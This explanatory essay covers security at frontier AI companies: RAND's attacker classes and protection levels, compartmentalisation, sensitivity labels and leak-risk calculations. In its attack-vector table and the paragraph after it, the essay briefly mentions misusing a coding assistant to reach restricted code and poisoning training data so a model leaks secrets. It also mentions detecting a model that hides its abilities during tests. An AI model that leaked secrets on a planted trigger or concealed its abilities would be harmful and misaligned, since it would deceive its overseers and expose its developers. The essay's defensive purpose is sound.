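# Secrecy and protection against eavesdropping in a frontier AI project

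## What a frontier AI project keeps secret, and who wants it

A frontier AI project is an effort to build an artificial intelligence system at least as capable as the best of its time. The few companies that run such projects, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all have information they want to keep from competitors, criminals and foreign governments. Some of it is in computer files, which ordinary computer security can protect. Much of the rest passes between people in documents, chats and meetings. To protect that part, companies draw on practices that governments developed for military and intelligence secrets. They limit who may know a secret, check and monitor the people who know it, set aside rooms for discussing it, and search those rooms for hidden microphones.

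### Four kinds of secret

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the research, data and computing power used to develop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so.

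The weights of a frontier model also fill terabytes of storage, so a thief has to get into a server and move a very large file out of it, and a security team can watch for traffic of that size. Even so, RAND knew by 2024 of one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops.

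An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Examples include a new architecture (the structure of a model before training begins), a better way to clean training data, and a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. An insight may take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, or it may fit into a few sentences. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) saw no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. One of their examples is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its inventors published it, but if they had wanted to keep it secret, an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could have given it away.

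The companies take this risk seriously. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. It also reports that Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, an AI safety non-profit, access similar to that of its own employees, but withheld model architectures because it thought they were likely to leak.

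A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight can be used in every model the thief builds afterwards, provided that the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to build any. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, remarked in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that whoever steals chip secrets still has to manufacture the chip, whereas AI is code and a thief can reuse it quickly. That is true of weights, but it is true of insights only if the recipient is already well equipped, which in practice means a rival company or a state.

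A company also conceals the existence, abilities and planned release dates of models it has trained but not yet released. HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relaying a report by Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are developing unreleased versions that perform well above anything the public can use. This kind of secret can leak through a test score or a release date, without anyone copying a file. Even that much can help a rival, whose researchers learn that a line of work pays off before they have spent anything on it. The secrecy usually doesn't last long, because outsiders can study a product once it is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reproduce.

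The fourth kind is business and government plans, including acquisitions, prices, product schedules, and what a company means to offer a ministry or ask of it. People often settle these matters in conversation before writing them down, so anyone who attends, overhears or records the meeting can learn them. In September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026), people regularly used the room to discuss research, product plans, business opportunities and dealings with governments.

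### What a memory or a small recorder can carry

Eavesdropping threatens some of these secrets much more than others. Telephone-quality speech takes about 64 kilobits a second, or 29 megabytes an hour, so a terabyte would hold nearly four years of continuous talk. No one can memorise a frontier model's weights or read them aloud in a meeting, so a listening device is useless for copying them. It can pick up an insight, the news of an unreleased model or a negotiating position, each of which takes only a minute or two to say.

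The main protections for weights are technical ones around the servers. A thief may still learn from an overheard conversation who has access or how the defences work, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard eavesdropping on such conversations as one step in a far more complicated operation. For insights, they count eavesdropping among the high-priority threats. Insights are also stored in code and documents, where someone who breaks into the computers can steal them, so a project needs computer security as well as secrecy among people and searches of rooms.

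Discussions of this subject often use terms from government practice. An insider is a person with legitimate access who leaks, steals or records information, whether deliberately or through carelessness. The term covers both an engineer who sells documents and one who talks too freely at a conference. Need to know is the rule that a person gets information only if their own task requires it, whatever their rank. OpenAI, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes it, resembles a company without this rule. According to five people familiar with its practices, anyone who could open the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

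A compartment is a body of information with its own list of people who may see and discuss it. The project reads a person in to a compartment by formally admitting them and telling them the compartment's rules. Two researchers of equal seniority who sit side by side may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other.

A listening device is any equipment, hidden or misused, that records or transmits speech, and an ordinary phone can serve as one. A sweep, known professionally as technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM), is a systematic search of a room for such devices. Scripps News' *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’* (2026) reports that a regular sweep found the OpenAI recorder. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building made to US government rules for handling compartmented secrets. Sweeps and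 SCIFs protect against listening devices and sound that carries through walls, but not against an insider who remembers a secret. For that, a project has to rely on limiting who learns the secret and choosing those people well.

### Who wants the secrets

Competitors stand to gain most directly from insights and product plans, and they may not need a spy to get them, because staff often move between companies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files with them, and a similar claim by Elon Musk's xAI. A job offer can also lead to theft even if the recruiter doesn't ask for documents. In March 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to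 Axios's summary, the indictment dates the first thefts to 2021, shortly after a Chinese AI start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer.

States have commercial and military reasons to want the same material. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the incentives to steal unreleased models are strong and that Chinese hackers increasingly have the means. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking rose by 150 per cent in 2024. That figure covers all industries, so it is evidence of capacity but weak evidence about AI companies in particular. AI companies also prepare their staff for spies who approach them in person. In one OpenAI training scenario that Mint describes, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy.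 OpenAI has also warned of people who offer money, listen in cafés or attempt seduction, and Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

A criminal gang is unlikely to have the computing power to train a frontier model from a stolen recipe, but it can sell the recipe to someone with enough computing power.

Journalists want to publish what they learn, and their sources are often employees who believe the public ought to know. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that such disclosures are probably the only way the public, and even regulators, can find out whether a company keeps its voluntary safety promises, and that some dangers could arise inside a company long before it releases a model. It also grants that executives have reason to fear staff who give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A security team can at first have trouble telling an employee who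 talks to a reporter from one who talks to a foreign agent, though the harm they do is hardly comparable.

RAND's scale sorts attacks by operational capacity, not by motive, into five classes from OC1 to OC5. Operational capacity means the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for one operation, and the examples are illustrations.

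| Class | Resources behind one operation | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some security skill, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist tries a list of leaked passwords on every company login page he can find |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | A freelance hacker probes an AI company for a fortnight and moves on when nothing opens |
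| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A disgruntled researcher copies design notes before leaving for a competitor |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications | A foreign intelligence agency works on a company's staff and networks as one of its many targets that year |
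| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | A great power makes the theft of one company's next model a national priority |

The same government can therefore be OC4 most of the time and OC5 when it wants a particular thing badly enough. OC3 is unusual in covering both a single employee and a criminal syndicate. RAND grouped them because a robust defence costs about the same against either, though the measures overlap only partly.

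### How RAND matches attackers to levels of protection

By 2024 several AI companies had published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but the policies contained no concrete plans for it. RAND wanted to give companies and policymakers a shared way to judge how much protection a given set of security measures provides. It considered only the theft of weights, partly because a thief gains so much from them and partly because they are easier to defend than the alternatives. RAND noted that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it.

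The authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessed passwords and bribes to a military takeover of the building. They estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only common defences. They then defined five security levels, each matched to the attacker class of the same number. A measure against a method first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Eight of the 38 methods, for example, looked infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and its own staff can ignore them.

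The scheme first addresses insiders at the third level. A company that stops at the second level has made no provision for them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices also first appear at the third level, among the physical protections for weights.

The scores summarise expert opinion. The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and much less about human spying, physical intrusion and eavesdropping. They also differed more over the strongest attackers than over weaker ones. The levels are therefore least certain for the attacks that matter most for spoken secrets. RAND suspected that its estimates might be too low, since many of the national security experts it consulted said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. It accordingly says only that a system at the fifth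 level "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since used that level as the starting point for a standard for AI data centres.

RAND offered its levels as a benchmark for security teams to adapt, not as a standard. Its 2026 report extends them from weights to insights. Neither report sets levels for business plans or the existence of an unreleased model, so a company has to decide for itself how much protection those deserve.

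## Deciding what must be secret and how strictly

A project that gives every document the same protection will either guard its best secrets too weakly or make ordinary work impractical. Someone therefore has to list the sensitive items and, for each one, judge the harm if it leaked, name the attacker to resist, choose a level of protection, and set a date to review the decision. RAND's insight report, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, helps mainly with the attacker and the level of protection. The authors leave the choice of secrets to the company and describe what it would probably have to do to keep a particular insight from a particular class of attacker.

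### Listing the items and judging the harm

Each entry on the list should record every form the secret takes. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore chose not to match particular protections to particular kinds of insight. They suggest asking how complex an insight is, how many people need it for their jobs, where it exists, and whether outsiders could infer it from the finished product.

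Models belong on the list too, including those no customer will ever use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, recommends a full inventory of the models a company runs internally. Some of these have no safety guardrails, because staff need to test what the model can do without them. Researchers train others to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. A company may never check these variants for dangerous abilities because it doesn't intend to release them. An inventory limited to models planned for release would miss some of the riskiest ones. The commentary also suggests including training data and proprietary algorithms.

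The harm from a leak depends on who can use what leaked. A better way to train a model from scratch mainly helps a well-equipped rival or state, but methods that developers apply after training are much cheaper to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of these methods could let a small team, or even one person, strengthen a model that anyone can download. If the added ability is dangerous, the public bears the harm. They call it highly contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread, and they take no position on it.

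### Naming the attacker

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts to find out which attackers can use which methods. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Participants received worksheets two weeks beforehand and judged how feasible each attack was and how well each defence worked. The researchers converted these yes-or-no judgments into a five-point scale, then compared the strength of attackers with the strength of defences to find levels that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Finally, they collected comments on a draft from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

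The panel had more expertise in security than in research. Four participants were security engineers, four had led security teams, three specialised in human spying and three in hardware, but only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Their views on how attackers work therefore deserve more weight than their views on how much a rule would slow a laboratory down. Readers can't check how close the ratings were, because the appendix that should contain the scores covers compartments instead.

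The result is a catalogue of 44 attack methods, which RAND calls vectors, in nine categories.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company hasn't updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Finding a flaw that lets the attacker forge a login |
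| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy of a design document |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Using a coding assistant to see code that the user may not open |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing an insight out of a researcher in friendly conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Hiding a recorder in a conference room |
| Unauthorised physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
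| Supply chain attacks | 4 | Planting malicious code in software that the company uses |

RAND's 2024 report on weights supplied 38 of the 44. Only one of the six new ones is a purely technical attack: poisoning training data so that the finished model later leaks secrets. The others are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over shoulders, elicitation (steering a conversation so that the other person reveals more than they realise), and the knowledge former employees take with them.

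The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to great powers (OC5). They gave similar ratings to exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, and to tampering with shared software. These methods succeed mostly because the defender makes a mistake, so the attacker needs little skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which hired testers tried to gather sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

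Even a company that decides it only needs to resist weak attackers therefore can't ignore the human routes. Stronger attackers can also use other methods, such as tampering with hardware before delivery, which the experts thought much harder for OC1 and OC2. But a feasible attack may still be unlikely. An amateur could overhear a researcher in a bar, but he would have to pick the right bar and understand what he heard.

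### Choosing a level

RAND numbers its insight levels to match its weight levels and its classes of attacker. Each insight level includes the measures from the levels below it and the measures for weights at the same level. Insight level 3, for example, includes the sweeps for unauthorised devices from weight level 3. A company can still choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it expects thieves to target the weights.

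| Insight level | What it adds for insights | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights; test models kept off the public internet; software that detects intruders on important computers | Minimal; ordinary good practice |
| 2 | Encrypted disks; no sensitive insights in personal email or unmanaged chat apps; sharing only with teams that need the material; security training; exit procedures; protection for staff who report security concerns | Low |
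| 3 | Formal sensitivity labels and named compartments; company devices only; no USB drives without special permission; clear desks; background checks; software that flags unusual behaviour; screens and whiteboards out of sight of windows | Noticeable limits on how and where people work, comparable to defence contracting |
| 4 | Systems cut off from the internet; no Wi-Fi or personal devices in secure areas; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; travel approval; disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to pressure; searches on leaving | A different way of running the organisation, with long preparation |
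| 5 | Insight work only at approved secure sites; government clearance or equivalent vetting; no one in two top compartments; travel restrictions; possibly living quarters on site | Years of preparation, probable need for government help, and no exceptions even when systems fail |

The table lists burdens but no prices because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate monetary costs. They think many AI developers may already meet the first two levels, and that a company can reach the third and still be recognisable as a company. Most of the difficulty begins at the fourth level. There, an employee may need permission to travel abroad, and the company reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work. It may also give different people slightly altered versions of a secret document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Developers also have to give up AI coding assistants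 that run on another company's servers.

The higher levels take time to introduce because they require secure buildings, vetting programmes and trustworthy suppliers. The authors advise any organisation that may need level 3 or above within several years to start preparing early. They don't rank the measures within a level, so a security team with a limited budget has to decide for itself which to introduce first.

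The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels, the danger from insiders, and the need to divide insights into compartments. They disagreed about physical security. Some experts with a background in conventional computer security doubted that soundproofing, shielded facilities and similar measures were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence services thought these measures were essential for protection against states. Each group probably knows best the attacks it has spent its career on, and the report contains no data on attacks against AI companies that could show which group is right.

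They also disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the loss of productivity and openness that strong security would cause. Both sides accepted that the threat and the losses were real. An outside panel can't decide whether the losses are justified without knowing the secrets.

A company should also compare the security level it wants with the level it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale for weights, which is too low to stop a well-resourced state. It recommends that internal models riskier than any on public sale be protected against at least OC4. If the level 3 estimate is right, a company that assigns level 4 to an item is committing to measures it mostly hasn't built yet.

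### Labels that tell staff what to do

Staff can follow a decision about a file's secrecy only if they know about it when they open the file. At insight level 3, a company marks its documents with labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted". People working on Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, have proposed a more detailed scheme called SenL (sensitivity level). luiscosio, a contributor who described it on the forum Hacker News, compares it to a practical clearance system for AI assets.

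Under SenL, a laboratory labels each asset by how dangerous its loss would be. The assets include weights, training data, test questions, the tools that AI agents use, and the settings of a deployed model. The label determines who may open the asset, where it may run, what the system must log, and whether two people have to act together. The five tiers run from SenL-1 to SenL-5, and the higher ones require stricter vetting of staff. Two items in the same project can therefore have quite different rules, and an engineer doesn't have to work out the rules from scratch for each file.

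Another forum member objected that attackers can always learn about a model by using it, so locking up its files resembles security through obscurity. luiscosio answered that the group was testing very narrow channels through which people might use far more capable future models. The objection partly holds for current products, since researchers have extracted part of the internal structure of OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. But some training methods leave no obvious trace in a model's answers, and labels still make sense for those.

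The scheme is a proposal without a long record of use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is at version 0.1, and its drafters expect to revise it significantly. It is based on a US government catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies falls short of level 5 and will probably still fall short when AI systems can automate AI research.

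### What the companies have promised

A company's public promises may set a minimum level of protection for some of its secrets. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies as of December 2025. Eleven of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contained measures to protect model weights. Protecting algorithmic insights was not among the nine common elements METR identified.

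All three laboratories tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities:

- **OpenAI**, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, required security controls during development for any model that reached its "High" threshold, which means a significant increase in an existing risk of severe harm. For a model at the "Critical" threshold, which brings a new kind of threat, it required safeguards during development even if it had no plans to release the model.
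- **Google DeepMind**, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures.
- **Anthropic**, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, paired each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards.

Companies revise these texts, and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so anyone holding a company to a promise should check which version is in force. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with a section on security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that it shows a clear gap between the company's present security and its goal for roughly the next year. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes at least one measure from RAND's weight level 4, a rule that computers may run only approved programs. The commentary credits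 OpenAI with accepting that an unreleased model may need more security than a released one, but finds the details of what OpenAI would do, and when, vague or missing.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. They are less helpful for protecting spoken secrets, because a company could fully keep its promises about model weights and still have no rule about researchers explaining training methods over dinner.

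### How long a secret keeps its value

The date for review should depend on how quickly a secret loses its value. For a method that saves computing power, a rough calculation is possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. If *r* is the yearly improvement and a new method cuts the computing power needed by a factor of *k*, the method is worth this much of a lead:

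lead in months = 12 × ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*r*)

For a method that halves the computing power needed, *k* is 2. At a rate of threefold a year, the lead is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 7.6 months. At sixfold a year, it falls to about 4.6 months. The table also includes a slower and a faster rate, and a method that saves only a fifth of the computing power.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Lead from halving it | Lead from saving a fifth |
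|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 months | 1.5 months |
| Tenfold | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |

Both main rates are uncertain. RAND gives the threefold rate without a margin of error, for a period that ended in 2023. The sixfold rate is an assumed figure for the case where progress has sped up since then. The range of 3.6 to 12 months in the table shows how much the answer depends on the rate, but it isn't a confidence interval. A planner can reasonably conclude that halving the computing power is worth some months, and probably not several years.

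Rivals can also catch up by buying more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplied by a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that is a fifteenfold gain each year, and a rival improving at that pace makes up a factor of two in about three months.

The calculation measures how far ahead a method puts its owner, which may differ from how long the secret lasts. A rival might discover the same method next week or never, and some insights lose their value because something better replaces them. A sensible review date for such a method is therefore well before the estimated lead runs out, perhaps after three months, and the first thing to check is whether anyone has published it.

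A single training trick that stays secret for months doesn't justify a level 5 facility that takes years to build, because the trick would probably be common knowledge before construction finished. A company can justify the facility only if it expects to keep producing secrets that need it.

### Four sample decisions

The following items belong to an imaginary company that already meets insight level 3. The levels are judgment calls, and a company with different rivals or facilities could reasonably choose others.

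| Item | Harm if it leaked | Attacker to resist | Level | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that halves the computing power needed | A capable rival gains several months | OC3: insiders and industrial spies | Insight level 3 | After three months |
| A cheap technique that makes a downloadable model much better at helping people build biological weapons | Small groups gain a dangerous ability | OC4: foreign intelligence agencies | Insight level 4 | Yearly, or as soon as someone publishes it |
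| The existence and release date of a new model | Rivals adjust their plans and the launch loses its surprise | OC2: opportunistic professionals | Insight level 2, by analogy | On the day of release |
| A general method for detecting when a model hides its abilities during a test | Very little | None | Not secret | None |

A state might well want the training method, and level 3 won't reliably stop a state. But many engineers need the method for their daily work, and level 4 would restrict all of them to protect a lead that may end before the company has built level 4 facilities. If the company already had those facilities, it should use them.

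The weapons technique needs more protection, even though it may have no commercial value. Its danger doesn't fade when competitors improve their products, so the lead-time calculation doesn't apply. Since the company can't yet provide level 4, it should first ask whether it needs to keep the technique at all. If it does need to, it should hold as few copies as possible and seek government help.

RAND's levels don't cover news of the unreleased model, but the ordinary care of level 2 would prevent many leaks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system exposed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before its planned announcement. Level 2 won't stop a determined employee from telling a reporter, but the company can accept that risk because the news only needs to stay secret until launch.

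The company should publish the detection method because other developers could use it to make their own models safer, and the company would gain little by keeping it secret. It should still keep the exact test questions private, since a model that had seen them in training could pass without showing what it can do.

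## Restricting who knows

The imaginary company in the sample decisions gave its new training method insight level 3, so it must now set up a compartment for the method. Governments have used compartments to protect secrets at least since the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central organising principle for protecting insights, because a thief who gets into one compartment obtains only part of what the company knows, and because fewer employees know enough to reproduce a whole model.

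They also describe compartments as a compromise, because a company can't lock all its insights in one place as it can its weights. It has to settle for deciding who learns which insights.

### Setting up a compartment

The company first has to decide which facts belong in each compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest drawing boundaries according to who needs the information and what form it takes, with tighter boundaries around insights that are easy to pass on or stay valuable for a long time. They leave the number of compartments to each company. A company might separate new architectures from methods of preparing training data, or research prototypes from the systems customers use. It might also separate general improvements from techniques that matter mainly for dangerous abilities.

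A boundary that is too wide lets in people who need only a small part of the subject, while one that is too narrow forces staff to ask permission several times a day, and they will soon find ways around the rules. One practical test is to list the team's ordinary tasks from the past month and mark which ones required the secret itself and which required only a result. For example, the engineers who start training runs need the recipe, while the finance team needs only the bill. But a surprisingly small bill is a clue that the company has found a cheaper method, so the boundary should cover the cost figures as well as the code.

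Each compartment needs one owner who decides who joins and what information may leave, and a deputy to cover absences. The head of the team doing the work is usually a better choice of owner than a security officer, because the owner has to judge whether an applicant's task requires the secret. But a team leader wants the work to go quickly and may let people in too easily, so security staff should regularly check the list of members.

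The access list names each person and what they may open. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect documented approval for every addition, removal and temporary exception, and regular comparison of the list with the actual permissions on computers and doors. The list should also give each person's reason for access and an end date, without which access continues until someone notices that the task is over. Whoever writes the list can easily forget the system administrators, executive assistants, lawyers and contractors who can open the same files as the researchers.

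A code name lets people refer to a compartment in messages, agreements and permission settings without describing it. The key that links names to contents is also secret. Drawing the name at random from a prepared list is safer than letting the team choose, because teams like names that joke about or hint at their work. "Strawberry", OpenAI's name for its o1 reasoning model, revealed nothing about the project. ALPINE and SUMMIT, two code names that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use as examples, would be a poor pair because both suggest mountains, and an outsider might guess that the projects are related. The company should replace a code name once the press has connected it with its subject.

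To read someone in, the owner explains what is secret, whom the person may discuss it with, how to answer a curious colleague, and how to report a mistake. The person then signs a confidentiality agreement that gives the compartment's code name and rules. The rules have to be precise because people can be fired for breaking them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information, as Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (2026).

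A compartment's owner should read someone out when their task ends, which may be years before they leave the company. The owner takes their name off the list, every connected system automatically withdraws their access, and they hand back any notes and hear which obligations continue. Reading someone out stops them from learning more, but they still remember what they learned, so a researcher who has passed through five compartments remains a risk to all five for as long as those secrets matter.

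The compartment also needs its own code repository, document folder and chat workspace. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former engineer's account from July 2025, mentions several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and closer protection for revenue and spending figures. Calendars are easier to overlook. If the head of training, the head of chip purchasing and a patent lawyer start meeting every Tuesday, a colleague can learn something about the project from the guest list, even if the meeting's title is a code word. The company should hide the titles, guests and room bookings of such meetings, and give neutral names to training jobs on shared computers.

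The rules should also say where people may talk. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space. As he describes it, the rule would not stop an uncleared colleague at the next desk from listening. A stricter rule would allow discussion only in particular closed rooms and require whoever leads a meeting to check everyone present against the list before it starts.

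The company still can't train a model unless someone combines the work of several compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that software assemble the sensitive pieces only when a job needs them, then delete the assembled version or restrict access to it. Fewer people then need a complete copy. A chief executive can usually decide whether to fund a method by looking at its cost, benefits and risks, without seeing the recipe. People who need to see everything belong on a separate short list that records why each person has access and when it ends, as is done for everyone else.

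For the imaginary company's training method, the whole record could fit on one page:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Code name | LANTERN, drawn at random |
| Inside | The recipe, its settings, the experiments behind it, and cost figures that would reveal the saving |
| Outside | The finished models and their published test results |
| Owner | The head of the training team, with a senior engineer as deputy |
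| Access list | 40 people, each with a reason and an end date |
| Systems | One repository, one document folder, one chat workspace and one restricted calendar |
| Places for discussion | Two closed meeting rooms |
| Access to all compartments | Ten people across the company |
| Review | Every three months |

### Why the length of the list matters

A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of people. Suppose each person who knows a secret leaks it with probability *p* in a given year, and one person's behaviour has no connection with another's. The chance that one person keeps the secret is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them keep it is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore:

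chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent for 40 people and 99 per cent for 1,000, passing 50 per cent at 139 people. The 0.5 per cent rate is an illustrative assumption, so the table also includes a lower and a higher rate.

| People who know | 0.1% a year each | 0.5% a year each | 2% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
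| 40 | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If the company divides its 1,000 people into 20 separate compartments of 50, the chance that someone leaks something stays at 99 per cent, because the same 1,000 people still know something secret. But the chance of a leak from any particular compartment is only 22 per cent, so in an average year four or five of the 20 would leak. Without compartments, a single leaker could reveal everything.

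This benefit shrinks if people belong to several compartments. If each person belongs to three, the average compartment has 150 members and its yearly chance of a leak rises to 53 per cent. People with access to all 20 compartments are a greater danger, because a leak from one of them could expose everything. The yearly chance of such a leak is 5 per cent with ten of these people and 22 per cent with 50.

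The risk of a leak grows with time much as it does with the number of people who know the secret. Forty people have about a 12 per cent chance of leaking the training method over its estimated lead of 7.6 months. Over five years the chance would be 63 per cent, so a secret with lasting value, such as the weapons technique in the sample decisions, needs a much shorter list of people who know it.

The assumption that people leak independently often fails. A round of dismissals, a scandal or a rival's recruiting campaign can make many employees more likely to leak at once. Suppose *p* is 0.1 per cent in nine years out of ten and 4.1 per cent in the tenth, for an average of 0.5 per cent. Compared with a constant *p* of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak in a randomly chosen year falls from 18 to 12 per cent for 40 people, and from 99 to 67 per cent for 1,000. But in the bad year about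 41 of the 1,000 would be expected to leak, rather than five. The simple formula therefore overstates how often at least one leak occurs and understates how many people may leak in the same year.

People who know a secret along with 1,000 others may feel less responsible for it and less likely to be caught leaking it. A leak is also easier to investigate when only 40 people knew the secret. Dividing information into compartments does not protect it from an administrator whose account opens all 20, or from an intruder who takes over that account. Either could expose every compartment in an afternoon, even if everyone else is careful.

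### One request at five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Its training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of data so that her team can decide what to collect next. If the company has no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. In the table, ALPINE is the training team's compartment and SUMMIT is hers.

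| Insight level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief gains on her side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe | The recipe, and any other insight that employees can open |
| 2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| 3 | An ALPINE researcher writes a summary without the recipe's techniques or settings and sends it through a logged channel; the first transfer between the two compartments triggers an alert | The summary; further requests to other compartments may attract attention |
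| 4 | Two ALPINE members approve the request, and she receives a copy with a hidden mark that identifies her | The summary, but no key to ALPINE's files, even with control of every SUMMIT server |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so an administrative office forwards her request; two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device | The summary; reaching ALPINE itself takes a separate operation against its people or building |

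The boundary at level 2 depends on managers' judgment, while at level 3 computers enforce it. Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, and the company has independent assessors look for ways across each boundary. Level 5 also separates the compartments' buildings and suppliers, so that one tampered product can't expose several compartments. Anyone who moves between two top compartments may first have to spend a cooling-off period outside both.

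The example suits compartments well because Dr Chen needs only a summary. In research, a summary often isn't enough. If a training run fails because of an odd interaction between the recipe and the data, someone may have to see both to find the fault. A summary can also reveal more than its writer intended, especially if the recipient asks for ten of them over a year and compares them. The logs at level 3 help with this because they can show one person collecting pieces from several compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long Dr Chen would wait for her answer at each level, which a project would want to know before choosing level 5.

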